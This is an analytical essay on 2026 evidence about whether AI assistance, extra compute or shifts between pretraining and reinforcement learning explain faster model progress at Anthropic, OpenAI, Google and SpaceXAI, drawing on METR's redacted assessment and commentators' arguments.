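Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the speed-up is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison unfair. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later pace look more impressive.

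METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. Anthropic's training compute grew no faster than before, which is strong evidence that Anthropic did not speed up by turning to much larger runs.

The 80 percent figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more experiments. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Speeding up individual work that much can still lead to a much smaller improvement in the models, because experiments have to wait for chips however quickly staff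 write the code.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this the basis of an objection. Researchers and computers are useful only in combination, since someone has to think of each idea and a computer has to test it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

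If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the lab also doubles its research compute, progress runs twice as fast. With only the extra labour, it would run 1.46 times as fast. AI's direct contribution is therefore a little under half of the speed-up, and the rest requires the extra compute. Tadepalli, who puts AI's share at under 50 percent, thinks a lab whose researchers became more productive would have every reason to buy that compute.

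METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because Tadepalli's point concerns the compute used for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's result as evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck view, which holds that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But Davidson leaves open the possibility that experiment compute or hiring grew faster, and that some important methods appear only at larger training scales.

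METR's assessment is indirect evidence about pretraining because AECI measures finished models, so a doubling could come from RL, pretraining or both. Anthropic's loss also fell about twice as fast in 2026 if one counts its unreleased models, as one would expect if AI had sped up every kind of research by a similar amount. If one counts only released models, the change in loss is much smaller.

Improving the training text may be one of the easier jobs to hand to AI. An agent can try different mixtures of text, train a small model on each and keep the mixture that produces the best model. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past gains came from this kind of work. They think a large speed-up in this work is possible but did not test for one.

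OpenAI's evidence suggests a smaller effect. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The forum user Grendel1209 (2026) notes from the same data, in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900 percent since July and lines of code per person about eightfold, but that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar speedup, since its models are not far behind.

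The number of experiments is only a rough measure, because researchers with better tools might run the same number of more useful ones. Tadepalli's formula would also predict a flat number of experiments at a lab short of research compute.

The dates suggest that AI did not start OpenAI's recovery. The curve broke in February 2026, and the runs behind the break must have begun in 2025, when agents were weaker than those that managed 23 percent of tasks in March. dprkay guesses that an improvement in methods takes three to six months to show up through pretraining. If so, help from spring 2026's agents would have reached base models between summer and early autumn, in time to contribute to GPT-6.2 Astra but not to Spud.

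### One speed-up per lab

nostalgebraist thinks people have explained two similar events in two different ways. Observers credited reasoning models for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, but AI agents for Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody proposed agents as the cause of the earlier change, because they weren't good enough then. Both lines were roughly straight before and after the break, and Anthropic's was somewhat steeper than OpenAI's in both periods, which is how Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

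Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL explains both speed-ups. If the industry had sped up once from RL and again from AI research, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as in early 2024, and they aren't.

METR's assessment leaves some room for this answer. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details. One researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", which could be RL at larger scale, a better base model or something else.

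The argument is less convincing for the later part of 2026. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the explanation has to be the scale of its RL rather than its introduction. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. If the pace is still rising, help from steadily better agents would explain it more easily than a single change of method would. dprkay acknowledges that the scores are too noisy to settle this.

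If nostalgebraist is right, RL still gave its full benefit at Anthropic throughout 2026, and the lab's acceleration had little to do with a return to pretraining. Falling returns to RL would then be an even worse explanation for what happened there.

### Better base models and more productive RL

The chess models of Shen and colleagues gained more from RL after better pretraining. If frontier models behave the same way, labs would expand pretraining because RL works, which is the opposite of the claim that they returned to it because RL had stopped producing gains.

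Some evidence suggests that labs already plan pretraining around RL. For a given amount of compute, the Chinchilla optimum is the combination of model size and amount of training text that gives the lowest loss. Patel and Han say frontier labs train models on up to 100 times more text than this. The labs accept a higher loss than the same compute could achieve in exchange for a smaller model, which takes less compute to run during RL and in daily use.

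OpenAI's releases fit joint growth reasonably well. It pretrained a new base model for GPT-5.5, trained it with RL on 100,000 Blackwell chips, and later credited both kinds of training for Astra. But a lab would do the same if RL were becoming less productive and it was adding compute to compensate. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the same RL run on two base models of different quality, and no lab has published such a comparison at frontier scale.

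### Testing the allocation explanation at OpenAI

If pretraining slowed because labs moved compute elsewhere, moving it back should restore the old gains. If returns had fallen, larger runs should disappoint. If failed runs or missing hardware had held the labs up, progress should jump once those problems were solved.

The allocation explanation fits what OpenAI did after GPT-4.5 well. OpenAI moved compute in 2025, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz concludes from the flat loss curve that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

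It is less clear that allocation explains the recovery, because that depends on how fast loss was falling before the slowdown. METR's early line of 0.022 a year is the wrong comparison because it includes the slowdown. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08 within about a year, so OpenAI's pace in 2026 is at most about twice the pace before the slowdown. By this comparison, much of the apparent acceleration is a return to the earlier pace. However, the comparison uses only two early models and ignores how much compute went into them.

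The allocation explanation is about compute, so a fairer test uses the gain GPT-4.5 showed for a tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI used only Abilene, Astra had at most about six times GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. At that rate, Astra's loss should have fallen by 0.026, or by 0.061 with the illustrative tokenizer correction, but it fell by 0.115.

Extra compute therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of OpenAI's improvement. The share could be higher if OpenAI also used the Fairwater sites, or if the loss curve exaggerates progress because it uses only code. It could also be lower, because better methods inflate GPT-4.5's rate.

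Falling returns to pretraining explain the earlier slowdown less well. Spud, Astra and the unreleased model all had lower losses than the small base models they followed, and the gains grew over the year. OpenAI's results best fit a jump in progress after it repaired its methods. Part of that jump came from chips it had not been using for pretraining, and it is fair to credit that part to how it allocated its compute.

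The allocation explanation could still hold if labs moved people and experiments as well as final runs. If OpenAI had given its pretraining researchers too few chips in 2024 and 2025, their methods would have stalled too, and giving the chips back would have led to many better methods in a short time. Brockman's account of two years of research coming together in Spud suggests that the work went on throughout, but neither he nor OpenAI has said how much compute those researchers had.

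### Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI

The same test hardly applies at Anthropic, because its pretraining never stalled for long. Its published figures were flattest in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If METR is right that training compute grew no faster than before, and McCandlish is right that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic had no large amount of compute to move back to pretraining.

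Mythos may be an exception. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI systems that improve themselves), Mowshowitz (2026) says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out, since they kept improving quickly afterwards. There could have been both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have had the training compute one would expect from Anthropic's trend, and that the smaller Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had less. That would make a big improvement at Mythos consistent with METR's finding, because training compute would not have grown unusually fast.

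In either case, a larger base model did not disappoint Anthropic, so its record does not support the idea that returns to pretraining had fallen. The record also suggests that a lab can keep lowering its loss through better methods and training text without making its runs dramatically larger.

The better pretraining that Google credited for Gemini 3 came months before OpenAI's recovery, though Google has published no loss curve. If Google was still making good progress then, the slowdown did not happen across the whole industry at once, and there is less need for an explanation that relies on every lab making the same choice.

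SpaceXAI should be the clearest case for the allocation explanation. Its RL compute caught up with its pretraining compute as early as Grok 4, so further RL would have become expensive there first. Four months after Grok 4, Musk announced a base model twice as large, as the explanation would predict. But the company has published neither the loss nor the compute of a larger successor, so there is no result to test the explanation against.

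### The missing division of compute

All these tests use pretraining loss or the quality of finished models, because no leading lab has published how it divided its training compute between pretraining and RL in 2026. Without those figures, it's impossible to tell whether labs moved compute back to pretraining.

Suppose a lab spends 10 units of compute on training in 2025, half on pretraining and half on RL. Its training compute then grows fourfold in a year, roughly You's figure for the largest training runs.

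| RL's share in 2026 | Pretraining compute | RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 28 units | 12 units |
| 50 percent | 20 units | 20 units |
| 70 percent | 12 units | 28 units |

Only the lab in the first row gave pretraining a larger share of its compute, and even that lab more than doubled its RL compute. The lab in the last row was shifting towards RL the whole time. But pretraining compute more than doubles in every row, so from outside all three labs would seem to have returned to pretraining. Because total compute grows fourfold, pretraining compute shrinks only if its share falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

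dprkay thinks that RL already takes a very high share of training compute and may be unable to double it again. If so, the middle row is a reasonable guess for 2026. It matches the crossover that You forecast in 2025, and it supports a milder form of the allocation explanation, in which pretraining stopped losing ground but did not win any back. dprkay offers the high share as an impression, without a measurement behind it.

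Even if labs published how they divide compute between pretraining and RL, some of it would be hard to classify. Labs use models to write text for the next pretraining run, as Patel and Han note. The compute that generates this text belongs to neither stage. A model that has been through RL may also write better text, so some of the compute used for RL can later lower pretraining loss.

Epoch AI says there is too little public data on the compute used for RL and other post-training to establish a reliable trend. It attributes progress during a year with little growth in training compute to better training data, which would not require labs to move chips between pretraining and post-training.

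METR is the only outside group known to have seen such figures. Anthropic gave it measurements of pretraining and RL, along with the training compute in each domain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
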